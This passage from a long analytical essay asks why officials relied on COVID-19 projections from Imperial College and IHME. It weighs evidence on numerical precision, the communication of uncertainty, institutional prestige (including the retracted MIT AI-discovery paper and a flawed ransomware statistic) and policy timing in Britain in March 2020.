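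In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2020) applied the argument to the pandemic, mainly to Imperial's Report 9. He criticized the team for assuming compliance rates without justifying them and for recommending suppression after considering only the effects on health care. Ferguson and colleagues had openly left the social and economic costs for others to assess. But costs that nobody has estimated are easy to leave out of a briefing that includes estimated deaths. Manski's broader criticism, that modelers did little to quantify their uncertainty, applies more to the headline estimate of 510,000 deaths than to the rest of the report, which gave results for several values of R0.

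The ranges that Manski's alternative produces can be honest but too wide to guide policy. With Francesca Molinari, he calculated bounds on infection rates from the available data, using only assumptions that few people would dispute. They found that by 24 April 2020, between 0.4% and 52.5% of people in Illinois had caught the virus, and between 1.7% and 61.8% of people in New York. Manski suggests that governments facing such uncertainty should try different policies in different places and shift toward whatever works. That is harder with an infection that crosses regional borders, and a government that expects its hospitals to fill within weeks may not have time to learn from the comparison.

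### Numbers that look impersonal

Porter's explanation is more political than psychological. In his book *Trust in Numbers* and a later essay, *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he argued that heavy reliance on numbers is often a sign of weakness. Officials whom everybody trusts can simply use their judgment, but those who face suspicious legislators, rival agencies and lawsuits need a justification that does not look like a personal opinion. A figure calculated by fixed rules provides one.

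His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. For decades it had an easy relationship with Congress, whose committees wanted projects for their own districts and did not check the arithmetic closely. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that the benefits of any flood-control project exceeded its costs. As projects grew, electricity companies and railroads that feared competition sent representatives to hearings to challenge the Corps's figures, and the Corps had to explain how it sampled freight traffic and what interest rates it assumed.

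The worst conflict was over a dam on the Kings River in California, which both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build. Under a presidential directive, the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits was to decide the matter, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau. After more than a decade of open fighting, a uniform method seemed the only way to avoid a repeat, and agencies developed one under the supervision of the government's budget office. The economists who took over this work held what Porter calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". People accepted their figures because they believed the rules left the economists no discretion.

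This helps to explain why a minister facing criticism would rather cite a projection than a hunch. It fits the Covid-19 models less well, because no fixed rules determined what went into them. The Imperial team chose its compliance rates, and IHME chose how many days of delay to count for each missing measure. Those figures could look impersonal only to people who did not know how much judgment had gone into them.

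Porter's history also shows a benefit of requiring the Corps to publish figures: its opponents then had something definite to attack, and the methods became more explicit. *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025) similarly defends formal statistical rules, arguing that they force policymakers to state their models and values, which gives critics a basis for informed debate. This defense depends on someone having the time and skill to argue.

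### Equations and graphs added for show

Neither Manski nor Porter ran experiments on readers. A direct test is to add something technical but worthless to a text and see whether people rate the text more highly.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether meaningless mathematics changes how people judge research. The participants were 200 American adults, recruited online, who all reported a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. It announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included a formula from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The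 formula meant nothing in either context.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the formula, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain is real but modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not give higher ratings when the formula was included. The sample had only sixteen medical graduates, too few to tell whether the formula swayed them. Experience of reading research did not help, since the formula impressed people who had read over 100 reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspected that training in mathematics protects people, but pointed out that the experiment had not tested this, and graduates in different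 fields also differ in other ways.

The participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, nothing depended on their answers, and they saw only an abstract. A minister's adviser has more material and more reason to be careful, but less time, and may know no more mathematics than Eriksson's humanities graduates.

The evidence on graphs is weaker. Tal and Wansink reported in 2014 that adding trivial graphs or formulas to an advertisement made it more persuasive and strengthened people's belief that the product worked. This is close to the claim that a clean chart makes a weak policy model more persuasive. But FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replication attempts, lists one attempt to replicate the study, by Dragicevic and Jansen in 2018, and records it as failed. The title of their paper, *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, raises a problem for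 this whole line of research, because a chart can make a claim more convincing by helping readers understand it rather than by looking polished.

A widely cited study by McCabe and Castel found that pictures of brain scans made scientific claims more credible. According to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, a team led by Robert Michael repeated the experiment with 197 people and found no hint of the effect.

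### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Manski's informants assumed that an audience trusts a bare number more than one with a range around it. If they are right, modelers who hide their uncertainty gain more influence than those who admit it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people.

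In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text giving a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group saw a warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the figure alone and the range could easily be chance. Pooling the first four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning by 0.55. Ranges had no measurable effect on trust in the people who produced the figure.

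Three of the experiments concerned employment figures, but the fourth used net migration from the European Union, a subject that strongly divides the British public. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and recruited a national sample. Giving a range again did little harm to trust, and people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to the range. The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. The site randomly showed 1,531 readers one of three versions of an article on unemployment. Those who saw a range (3.7% to 4.1%) noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the others did.

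The wording of a range can still matter. In the third experiment, the article put the fall in unemployment at 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Readers who saw both the figure and the range trusted it about as much as those who saw only the figure. Trust fell by about half a point when the article gave the range without a central figure. Jewell and colleagues had recommended that IHME's charts show only the band of uncertainty. This result suggests that following their recommendation might have reduced trust in IHME, which may have been appropriate.

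These experiments were about present facts rather than forecasts, and participants did not have to act on the numbers. But *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of public health research, also reports mostly neutral or positive effects from stating technical uncertainty, with some exceptions, and finds that expressing it in words is riskier than giving a range. The belief that the client needs a single number looks mistaken, at least for the general public.

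However, the experiments also suggest that readers barely used the ranges. In the second experiment, some participants saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but this made no clear difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggested that readers may have needed something to compare the range with to know whether it was large or small. If so, an IHME chart with too narrow a range would have looked about as good to most people as one with a realistic range.

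### How officials read a range

Few experiments involve people who work in government. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people by video call and at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly program officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and staff of aid agencies.

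Participants first stated how much they thought a program, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrollment. They did this by spreading probability over a set of possible effects, which revealed both their best guess and how sure they were. They then saw new results, with ranges that Vivalt and Coville had varied at random, and stated their beliefs again. The standard for comparison was Bayes' rule, the formula for combining an old belief with new evidence:

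new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

where k = (variance of the old belief) / (variance of the old belief + variance of the new result).

Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new study finds 4. If the study's standard error is also 1, the weight on the study, k, is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, and the official should expect 3. If the standard error is 2, k is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the official should expect 2.4. Someone who ignores the standard error would reach the same estimate in both cases.

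The participants responded to the width of the range, but less than they should have, a tendency that Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. They also gave more weight to results that were better than expected than to results that were worse. In a simulation, a person with these habits who read six studies ended up with a range of belief 31% narrower than it should have been. Policymakers started out more confident than researchers despite knowing less about the programs, but the three groups did not differ detectably in how they handled new evidence.

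The direct test of variance neglect among these professionals was noisy, and the result was statistically clear in only one of three versions of the analysis. But another part of the survey shows that they noticed wide ranges around results and disliked them, even if they did not adjust their beliefs enough. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide a real sum between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice, drawn at random, would take effect. When the ranges around the results for cash payments stretched 5 points either side instead of 2, participants gave cash payments 8.4 percentage points less of the money (the average share was 36.4%) and gave research 5.7 points more.

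A follow-up with 877 people online showed that ranges are hard to interpret. Participants could buy information before guessing a program's effect. On average, they offered 22.4 tokens for the most precise result, which was worth 39.8 given their beliefs, and 17.4 for the least precise, which was worth 4.9. They also offered more for the same result with a 99% interval than with a 95% interval. Their offers were somewhat closer to the right values when they saw the sample size instead of an interval.

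Elected officials seem to care about sample size too. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors would pay to learn the results of evaluations, changed their beliefs in response, and valued larger studies more. But the mayors did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. They paid attention to sample size, which is an easy sign of quality to see, and less attention to whether the evidence applied to them.

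However, sample size does not help much with a policy model, because a simulation can be run 3,000 times without adding to what we know about how people behave in a lockdown. The ranges in these experiments are taken from real studies or modeled on them, and they reflect chance variation in a sample. IHME's ranges left out structural uncertainty, so an official who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would still have trusted them too much.

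Recent work still does not show whether these experimental results apply to policymakers. *What policymakers want*, a set of interviews about policy briefs on animal disease, reports that policymakers lack the time and expertise to challenge a brief and need to be able to take its content on trust. They said that regular conversation with scientists was the best way to build that trust, which gives the document itself a smaller role. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a real emergency, in which participants used forecast charts to decide whether to shut down an electricity grid. Some charts also stated how confident the forecasters were. But the researchers wanted to compare chart designs, not measure how experts decide, so they recruited members of the public, whose median score on a graph-reading test was 2 out of 4.

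### Peak dates, updates and death tolls

No experiment described above used the actual Covid-19 charts, so applying the results to them involves some guesswork.

IHME projected a separate peak date for each American state, so a governor could see when the worst day was expected, which a national total could not show. Early on, these dates depended heavily on how Wuhan's epidemic had responded to distancing, though their precision made them look like local knowledge. If governors resemble Brazilian mayors, few of them would have trusted the projections less because of this reliance on Wuhan. But a hospital manager needs a date to schedule staff, and someone who uses the only date available has not necessarily been swayed by its precision. Adding a range would probably not have reduced trust in IHME much.

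Frequent updates could have made officials too confident. Suppose an official treated each release as independent evidence, as precise as their initial belief. By Bayes' rule, three releases would halve the standard deviation of that belief. But successive releases mostly refitted the same curve to overlapping data, so the official's uncertainty should have fallen by much less. The updates also worked against IHME, because anyone who followed them could see the figures jump.

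Imperial's headline figure of "approximately 510 000 deaths" is the clearest case of misplaced precision. *Covid-19's known unknowns* argues that an honest version would have been "half a million", and that switching between Great Britain and the United Kingdom would alone change the figure by well over 10,000. The criticism is fair, but "half a million" would surely have alarmed ministers just as much. Leaving out the range, about 230,000 to 790,000, was more serious. The trust experiments suggest that ministers would have believed the team about as readily with the range attached. It is less clear whether they would have acted as quickly, because Vivalt and Coville's participants responded to wide ranges by moving money from the program to research, and the equivalent in March 2020 would have been waiting for better data.

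Little of the evidence that decorative polish persuades readers has been replicated. The graph and brain-scan effects failed to appear when other researchers repeated the experiments, and the equation effect rests on one experiment of 200 people, in which the equations did not sway technically trained readers. The evidence that people neglect ranges is stronger. Van der Bles and colleagues found this neglect, as did Vivalt and Coville, whose online test gave nearly identical results in 2016 and 2022. But people who neglect ranges will give too much credit to any number stated confidently, including those from the many less famous groups that were also modeling the epidemic. The habit can therefore explain why people believed a weak policy model, but not why officials listened to these two in particular.

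## The case that prestige and access decide

On the prestige account, officials who cannot judge a policy model rely on the reputation of the institution that made it, and they listen most to people who already advise them. That could explain why Imperial and IHME stood out in the spring of 2020, when many less famous groups also had estimates.

Reputation and access often go together, but reputation changes how readers judge a result, while access determines which results reach them. Access can help a group that is unknown to the public.

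### One paper, two names

The best evidence on reputation comes from academic publishing. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how much an author's name affects reviewers, using a paper by Vernon Smith, the 2002 Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student. Smith and Inoua were part of the research team, and the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* handled the paper as a real submission. According to a news account, *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, the team emailed some 3,300 researchers to ask for a review. Smith had more than 54,000 citations on Google Scholar at the time, and Inoua had 42. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither.

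| Name shown to reviewers | Share recommending rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua (little known) | 65% |

Reviewers all judged the same paper. Compared with showing no name, showing the name of the laureate, Smith, cut rejections by 25 percentage points, while showing the novice's name raised them by 17. Researchers were also more likely to accept the invitation to review when they saw Smith's name.

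Nobody knows how many reviewers should have rejected this paper, so the experiment cannot establish whether reviewers shown Smith's name were too lenient or those shown Inoua's were too harsh. But Smith and Inoua wrote the paper together, so a reviewer who treated the name as a sign of quality reached a verdict that depended on which of them the journal had named.

Peer review at a finance journal is very different from a cabinet meeting. The reviewers were specialists who could follow the argument, and the author's name still swayed them. Ministers know less about the subject, so they may rely on names more. But few ministers could name a leading epidemiologist, and they are more likely to react to the name of a university or to the adviser who passes the result on. British ministers also received SAGE's collective advice rather than one paper in isolation, and they had far more to lose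 from a bad decision than an anonymous reviewer does.

The experiment also compared extremes, since the gap in reputation between Smith and Inoua was much larger than the gap between Imperial and the other leading British groups. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, for example, is well known and is Imperial's partner in a publicly funded modeling unit. Although reputation may explain why ministers heard little from unknown groups, it does not explain why Imperial had more influence than its peers.

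### Imperial's seats

Imperial had been advising the British government on epidemics for almost two decades before Covid-19. Ferguson told the public inquiry that he had served on SAGE's predecessor during the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, and on every SAGE for an infectious disease since then: pandemic influenza in 2009, Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016 and Covid-19 in 2020. He had sat on SPI-M since its creation in 2008, and on an informal modeling group that preceded it. He had belonged to NERVTAG, the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, since its creation in 2014, and took part in two government pandemic exercises as an outside scientist. He received only travel expenses for this work.

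Ferguson said he represented his research center on these bodies as much as himself, since he mostly reported its results. The center had grown from about 50 people in 2007 to more than 150 by 2020. In 2008 it became the World Health Organization's first collaborating center for infectious disease modeling, a status that brings no money but lets the organization call on it for help. From 2014 it ran a research unit jointly with Public Health England, the government's health protection agency, and some staff held posts at both institutions. Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's, later became director general for data and surveillance at the agency's successor.

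A group in this position knows what officials are worried about and whom to call. It can also explain its results in person, which the policymakers interviewed about animal disease briefs called the best way to earn their trust. A university team without those seats might have produced an equally good simulation but had nobody to send it to.

However, defenders can reasonably say that Imperial earned its access through earlier good work. The government kept inviting Ferguson back after each epidemic, and the center had to compete to renew the funding for its joint unit in 2019. Access also seems to have ensured only that ministers would hear Imperial's results, not when they would respond. Ferguson had a place on SAGE, yet the inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month".

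When the people who produce a result also sit on the committee that evaluates it, nobody else there may be well placed to challenge them, though SPI-M-O did compare Imperial's results with those of other groups.

### IHME's reach

IHME made its name in global health statistics, not epidemic forecasting. The Nation, an American magazine highly critical of the institute, reports that IHME has received more than $600 million from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Gates created it in 2007 as a competitor to the World Health Organization's statisticians and brought in Murray from Harvard to run it. He wanted everyone to see it as "the definitive source of information". IHME estimates deaths and illness from hundreds of diseases, including in countries with few reliable death records, and its figures help direct billions of dollars in aid.

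The Gates Foundation is a major funder of Ferguson's center too, so money alone does not explain IHME's influence. IHME also had an unusually prominent outlet in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal where Murray has published more than 100 papers. In 2019 the journal's editor, Richard Horton, accepted a $100,000 prize from IHME, for which Murray had nominated him. Horton defends the relationship by arguing that publication exposes IHME's work to criticism from other scientists. Peter Byass, a professor of global health, replied that no reviewer could check a paper with 5,000 pages of tables.

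IHME reached the White House by a different route from Imperial's. Its Covid-19 work began with a request from its own university's hospitals. On 31 March 2020, within days of IHME's first national projection, Birx showed its charts at a briefing with President Trump beside her. Accounts of the charts' effect conflict. The Nation argues that IHME's relatively low projections appealed to a president eager to play down the danger, and that the charts suggested the epidemic would soon be over. It quotes the data scientist Youyang Gu, who thought that many states reopened because of them. According to the University of Washington's *Tracking a global hurricane*, the projections were sobering and helped persuade the administration to recommend that states stay closed for much longer.

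Both accounts could be partly right, since the same figure can justify strict measures in April and still encourage people to expect a normal June. Both also come from interested parties, a hostile magazine and IHME's own university, and both rest on the assumption that IHME mattered a great deal. In Birx's version, the task force had already reached the same numbers, so IHME played a smaller role. If she is right, IHME's name was useful mainly for presenting the decision to the public, and Murray's regular appearances on CNN would have helped with that too.

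Prestige can also discourage critics. Manjari Mahajan, a professor of international studies at the New School, published a study of IHME in 2019 in which a UNICEF official explained why the agency did not criticize the institute in public. UNICEF was receiving millions of dollars from the Gates Foundation for its polio campaign in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the official said, "We cannot jeopardize that campaign." This is one anonymous person's account, and the official feared losing Gates's money, not retaliation by IHME. Colin Mathers, who managed health statistics at the World Health Organization, told The Nation that he gave up a role as scientific adviser to IHME because Murray would not share basic information about how it made its estimates. IHME answers that its estimates are transparent and come with confidence intervals, and that alternatives exist for nearly everything it publishes.

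Such reluctance did not protect the Covid-19 model for long. Jewell and colleagues published their objections within weeks, and Etzioni criticized the model openly. According to The Nation, critics could do this because they had Covid-19 deaths to compare with the projections, whereas many of IHME's other estimates cover places where no such records exist. The fear that Mahajan documented probably mattered more before the pandemic, while IHME was building the reputation it brought to the White House.

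### The MIT paper on AI and discovery

Two papers about AI, both linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), show how widely a figure can spread before anyone has independently checked it. Both supplied the kind of figure that analysts put into policy models, though neither contains a policy model in the strict sense.

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper on the effects of an AI tool at an American company's research laboratories. The tool suggested new materials to more than a thousand scientists, some of whom received it earlier than others. Those with early access reportedly discovered 44% more materials, with the largest gains among scientists who were already best at choosing which ideas to test. MIT promoted the work, and it impressed a Nobel laureate in economics, according to *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming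 Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* (Dellinger, 2025). *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* cited it, according to Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

Two public institutions also relied on it:

- The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress dated 27 March, presented it as one of three case studies.
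- Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*, a speech on 1 April as president of the European Central Bank, cited it for the point that high performers gain most from AI in complex work. She went on to say that inequality in the labor market was likely to rise.

On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Privacy law prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its internal review. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledges in a footnote, had reported their concerns to the university. They said they were speaking publicly because the paper was affecting projections about AI and science even though no journal had published it.

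MIT had conducted its confidential review in early February, about seven weeks before the congressional briefing, so people inside the university had serious doubts while outsiders were still relying on the paper. Anyone who trusted the paper because of MIT's name was using out-of-date information and had no way to know it.

It is less clear that MIT's name persuaded the Congressional Research Service or Lagarde. Neither the briefing nor the speech links the paper to MIT. The Service pointed out that in all three studies it cited, some workers got the tool before others, which allows a fair comparison, so it may have chosen the paper for its design. Lagarde cited two other studies, on running a business and on investing, to support the same point. The prestige of MIT and its economists probably did more to bring the paper to their attention than to convince them.

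The Congressional Research Service removed the study from its briefing on the day of MIT's announcement and added a note explaining why. The original briefing had told Congress that the evidence conflicted, since AI tools helped less experienced workers most in two studies and the strongest workers most in the third. The two remaining studies agreed, but in the new version the Service still concluded that they highlighted "how much is still unknown" about which workers AI would affect most.

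### The 80% ransomware figure

The other paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), came from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The paper examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024, in which criminals typically lock or steal an organization's data and demand payment, and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to attackers who used AI.

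Siegel and colleagues listed eight criminal gangs that they regarded as users of AI, and those gangs' attacks add up to exactly 2,272. They therefore appear to have reached that figure by counting every attack by a listed gang, whether or not AI played any part in it. Removing LockBit alone, which accounts for 815 attacks, lowers the share from 81% to 52%. The reference given for LockBit is a general overview of the gang by the US government's cybersecurity agency.

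The claim also grew stronger as people repeated it. The main text described the attacks as "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", while the executive summary said AI drove 80% of attacks. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) announced that 80% of attacks were "now powered by AI" and urged policymakers, among others, to change their approach. In the trade press, TechRadar published *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. In September, Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) assured security professionals that the statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data".

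TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the ransomware gangs, calling the paper's findings "almost complete nonsense". He noted that the paper described Emotet, a malware operation defunct for years, as AI-driven. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was being updated. Siegel replied that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it, a much more modest claim than the one in the executive summary. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* says that the school also gave its accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

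It was mostly journalists and the group itself, not officials, who repeated the figure, so this case is weaker evidence about government than the discovery paper. It is better evidence about reputation, because the trade press presented the number as an MIT finding for months even though a careful reader could have found the flaw in the method by adding up one column.

Ransomware gangs do use AI, which makes a loose definition more misleading. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from a British defense and security think tank, describes leaked chats in which members of BlackBasta, one of the eight gangs, discussed using ChatGPT for phishing and for fixing code. Under the paper's method, such use could make all of a gang's attacks "AI-driven". More serious uses have since appeared. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports an attack in which a single hacker used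 AI agents to write exploit code, steal data and negotiate with the victim, although RUSI notes that a person still chose the target and oversaw each stage. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* brought a similar percentage back into the news. The share may well have risen since 2024, but "linked to" can cover anything from a better-written email to an automated attack.

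### When a name is a reasonable guide

One defense of status bias is that prizes are a measure of quality, so a famous name may be a sensible shortcut. The science commentator Anjana Ahuja considered this defense in a *Financial Times* column reproduced by the blog Equality by Lot (2022) and was not convinced. But it is stronger for a minister in an emergency than for a journal reviewer. The minister may have a day to decide and no way to check the work, and the group with the better record is probably the safer choice.

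The case for relying on an institution's name depends heavily on officials' lack of time, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose 80 of every 100 policy models from well-known institutions are sound, compared with 50 of every 100 from unknown ones. With no other information, officials should prefer the well-known institution. Now suppose a quick expert check passes 80% of sound models and 30% of weak ones. Of the 100 models from well-known institutions, 30 fail, and 16 of those are sound, or 53%. Of the 100 from unknown institutions, 55 pass, and 40 of those are sound, or 73%. After one rough check, officials should therefore prefer a model from an unknown institution that passed to one from a well-known institution that failed. Huber and colleagues found that people keep relying on the name even when they have the work in front of them and the training to assess it, so the shortcut is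 harder to defend in the advisers who brief ministers than in ministers themselves.

Even when there is no time to check a model, an institution's reputation is a poor guide outside the field in which it was earned. IHME was known for estimating the burden of disease, which involves reconstructing the past from patchy records. Predicting an epidemic that responds to people's behavior requires different methods, and IHME's first epidemic model left out transmission. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan describes its focus as the managerial and strategic side of the subject, but its ransomware figure was a claim about the technical methods of criminal gangs. Imperial's center, by contrast, had specialized in outbreaks for years, so its reputation was relevant evidence even though some of its model's inputs were poor.

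Reputation also misleads when only the author can see the data, because the value of a university's good name depends partly on colleagues and rivals being able to expose bad work. The discovery paper was within MIT's expertise and its design looked sound, so officials could not have found the problem by reading it more closely, but they could have asked whether anyone besides the author had seen the company's records.

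## The case that timing and political need decide

Ferguson was attending SAGE by late January 2020, but the British government did not order people to stay at home until 23 March. Imperial had the same reputation and the same committee seats throughout, so neither can explain why its results mattered so much more in mid-March than in February. On the timing account, officials take up a policy model when its results arrive just as a decision is due, especially when they support a choice that ministers will have to defend.

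### Policy windows

The idea comes mainly from political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. Officials notice problems, often because of a crisis. Specialists work out proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power takes an interest. Elections and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. When the three streams come together, a policy window opens, and people who have a proposal ready can present it as a solution to the current problem. Windows tend to close quickly, so a good proposal that arrives too early or too late may have no effect.

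Ministers can use a policy model to decide, in which case different results would have led to a different choice. They can also use it to justify to Parliament and the public a choice they have already made, or nearly made. The two uses look alike afterward because ministers present the model's results publicly in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to check when ministers saw the results, since results they saw only after choosing cannot have decided the matter. Another is to check whether the same message had any effect when ministers heard it earlier.

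### Britain from 2 to 23 March 2020

British ministers could have learned before Report 9 that half a million people might die. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch 2021) reconstructs what SAGE's members believed from its minutes and papers. In early March they assumed for planning purposes that 80% of the population would catch the virus and 1% of those infected would die, which means 520,000 deaths in a population of 65 million. SPI-M also warned of more than 500,000 deaths in its report of 2 March, according to *Johnson listened to his scientists*, a Reuters investigation reprinted by Eastern Eye. Ferguson had said much the same on national radio on 12 February.

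Officials called these assumptions the "reasonable worst-case scenario". In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023), Ferguson says the label made him uncomfortable because it made the outcome sound unlikely, when he thought it was the most likely one if the government did nothing more.

*Decision making in a crisis* (Nickson, Thomas and Mullens-Burgess, 2020), a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, compares SAGE's advice with ministers' decisions. The table below combines the study's timeline with the papers that Birch quotes. COBR is the committee through which the British government manages emergencies.

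| March 2020 | Advisers | Ministers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | SPI-M-O thinks sustained transmission in the UK highly likely | Prime Minister Boris Johnson chairs his first COBR meeting on Covid-19 |
| 3 | SAGE considers distancing for over-65s | The government publishes a plan to "contain", then "delay", the virus |
| 5 | SAGE supports isolating suspected cases and their households, and later the vulnerable | |
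| 9–10 | A draft SAGE paper calls using only some of the available measures "ideal" | Johnson says the government is preparing ways to slow the spread |
| 12 | | The government tells people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days and ends community testing |
| 13 | SAGE thinks the epidemic may be further advanced than it had believed | |
| 14 | | Johnson and his closest advisers agree in principle to a lockdown |
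| 16 | SAGE wants more distancing "as soon as possible"; Imperial publishes Report 9 | The government asks people to avoid unnecessary contact and work from home |
| 18 | SAGE supports closing schools | The government announces school closures |
| 20 | An SPI-M paper notes that nobody can "meaningfully model" a lockdown | The government closes pubs, restaurants and gyms |
| 23 | SAGE thinks cases are doubling every three to four days | Johnson orders people to stay at home |

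Until about 13 March, SAGE mainly feared doing too much too soon. Its members expected strict measures to last a few months at most. If those measures stopped the virus in the spring, most people would still be susceptible when the measures ended, and a larger wave would hit the health service in the autumn or winter. They therefore preferred to slow the epidemic and let immunity build up. Birch points out that this plan made sense only if no vaccine would arrive in time and people would not change their habits for long.

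Steven Riley, Ferguson's colleague at Imperial, disagreed. On 1 March he circulated a draft paper that compared 464,000 deaths in a rapid wave with 148 if the country suppressed the virus at once. He told the inquiry that the comparison had felt strange to write, but China had just committed itself to keeping the virus under control while restarting its economy, and he thought Britain had to consider the possibility. On 9 March he emailed the SPI-M secretariat to recommend three weeks of school closures, home working and any other possible distancing. Without such measures, he expected at least a partial collapse of the health service within those three weeks.

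Riley sent his paper to all of SPI-M-O the next morning. Within an hour Ferguson replied that the group should assess the options and not advocate one of them. He had already told Riley that people in policy circles knew a country could push R below 1, but did not want to take the measures required. On 11 March he wrote that there was "significant momentum behind the current strategy", and that policy would not change unless someone could "demonstrate convincingly" that it would fail. He also cited Treasury advice that six months of intense distancing would cause a deep recession. Riley repeatedly asked to see an economic analysis that compared such a recession with the cost of an uncontrolled epidemic, and told the inquiry that he never found one.

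Ferguson was also alarmed. Around 10 March he emailed Ben Warner, a Downing Street adviser, projections of deaths and demand for beds. He wrote that if the prime minister and cabinet understood these figures and still wanted to proceed, their decision had a rational basis. The worst outcome, he said, would be to choose mitigation, find the results unacceptable and then have to change course in the middle of a national crisis.

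Much of what changed over the following days was information about hospitals and the size of the epidemic. At SAGE on 13 March, Ferguson asked Stephen Powis, the medical director of NHS England, whether the health service could cope under the current plan. Powis said it could not, and over the weekend he supplied official figures for its emergency capacity. Ferguson had also sent members of his team to Public Health England to help its overwhelmed staff compile their data. The new data showed that the epidemic was at least two weeks further advanced than the surveillance figures had suggested. Ferguson estimated that it was perhaps 30 to 40 times larger than he and his colleagues had thought.

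Later estimates that Birch cites show how far the official counts understated infections. The UK had reported 112 cases by 2 March, when 20,000 to 28,000 people in England had probably already caught the virus. By 23 March, about two million had. Total infections had therefore doubled about every three and a quarter days, whereas on 16 March SAGE still thought that cases might be doubling every five or six. In one week, an epidemic grows about 2.4-fold if it doubles every five and a half days, and about 4.5-fold if it doubles every three and a quarter.

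### Did Report 9 cause the lockdown?

The best evidence that Imperial's work changed policy is that SAGE's papers from before 16 March contain no realistic discussion of long-term suppression. Birch found only temporary measures in them, typically lasting 13 to 17 weeks. Report 9 instead modeled closing schools and restricting contact whenever cases rose, which would be about two thirds of the time, until a vaccine arrived. On 16 March, SPI-M-O relied directly on Report 9 when it agreed that the government should follow this strategy as soon as practical. Two days later SAGE, which had avoided recommending school closures, supported them.

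The publication date also understates Imperial's influence, because officials had the results earlier. According to Nickson and colleagues, new papers from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine raised the projected demand for intensive care around 11 and 12 March, and SAGE discussed Imperial's results on 12 March. Downing Street agreed in principle to a lockdown on 14 March. At 3:37 a.m. on 15 March, Ferguson emailed the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, listing the minimum measures that would keep demand within the health service's capacity. These included closing schools and cutting contacts outside home and work by 75%. The report published the next day made a similar case.

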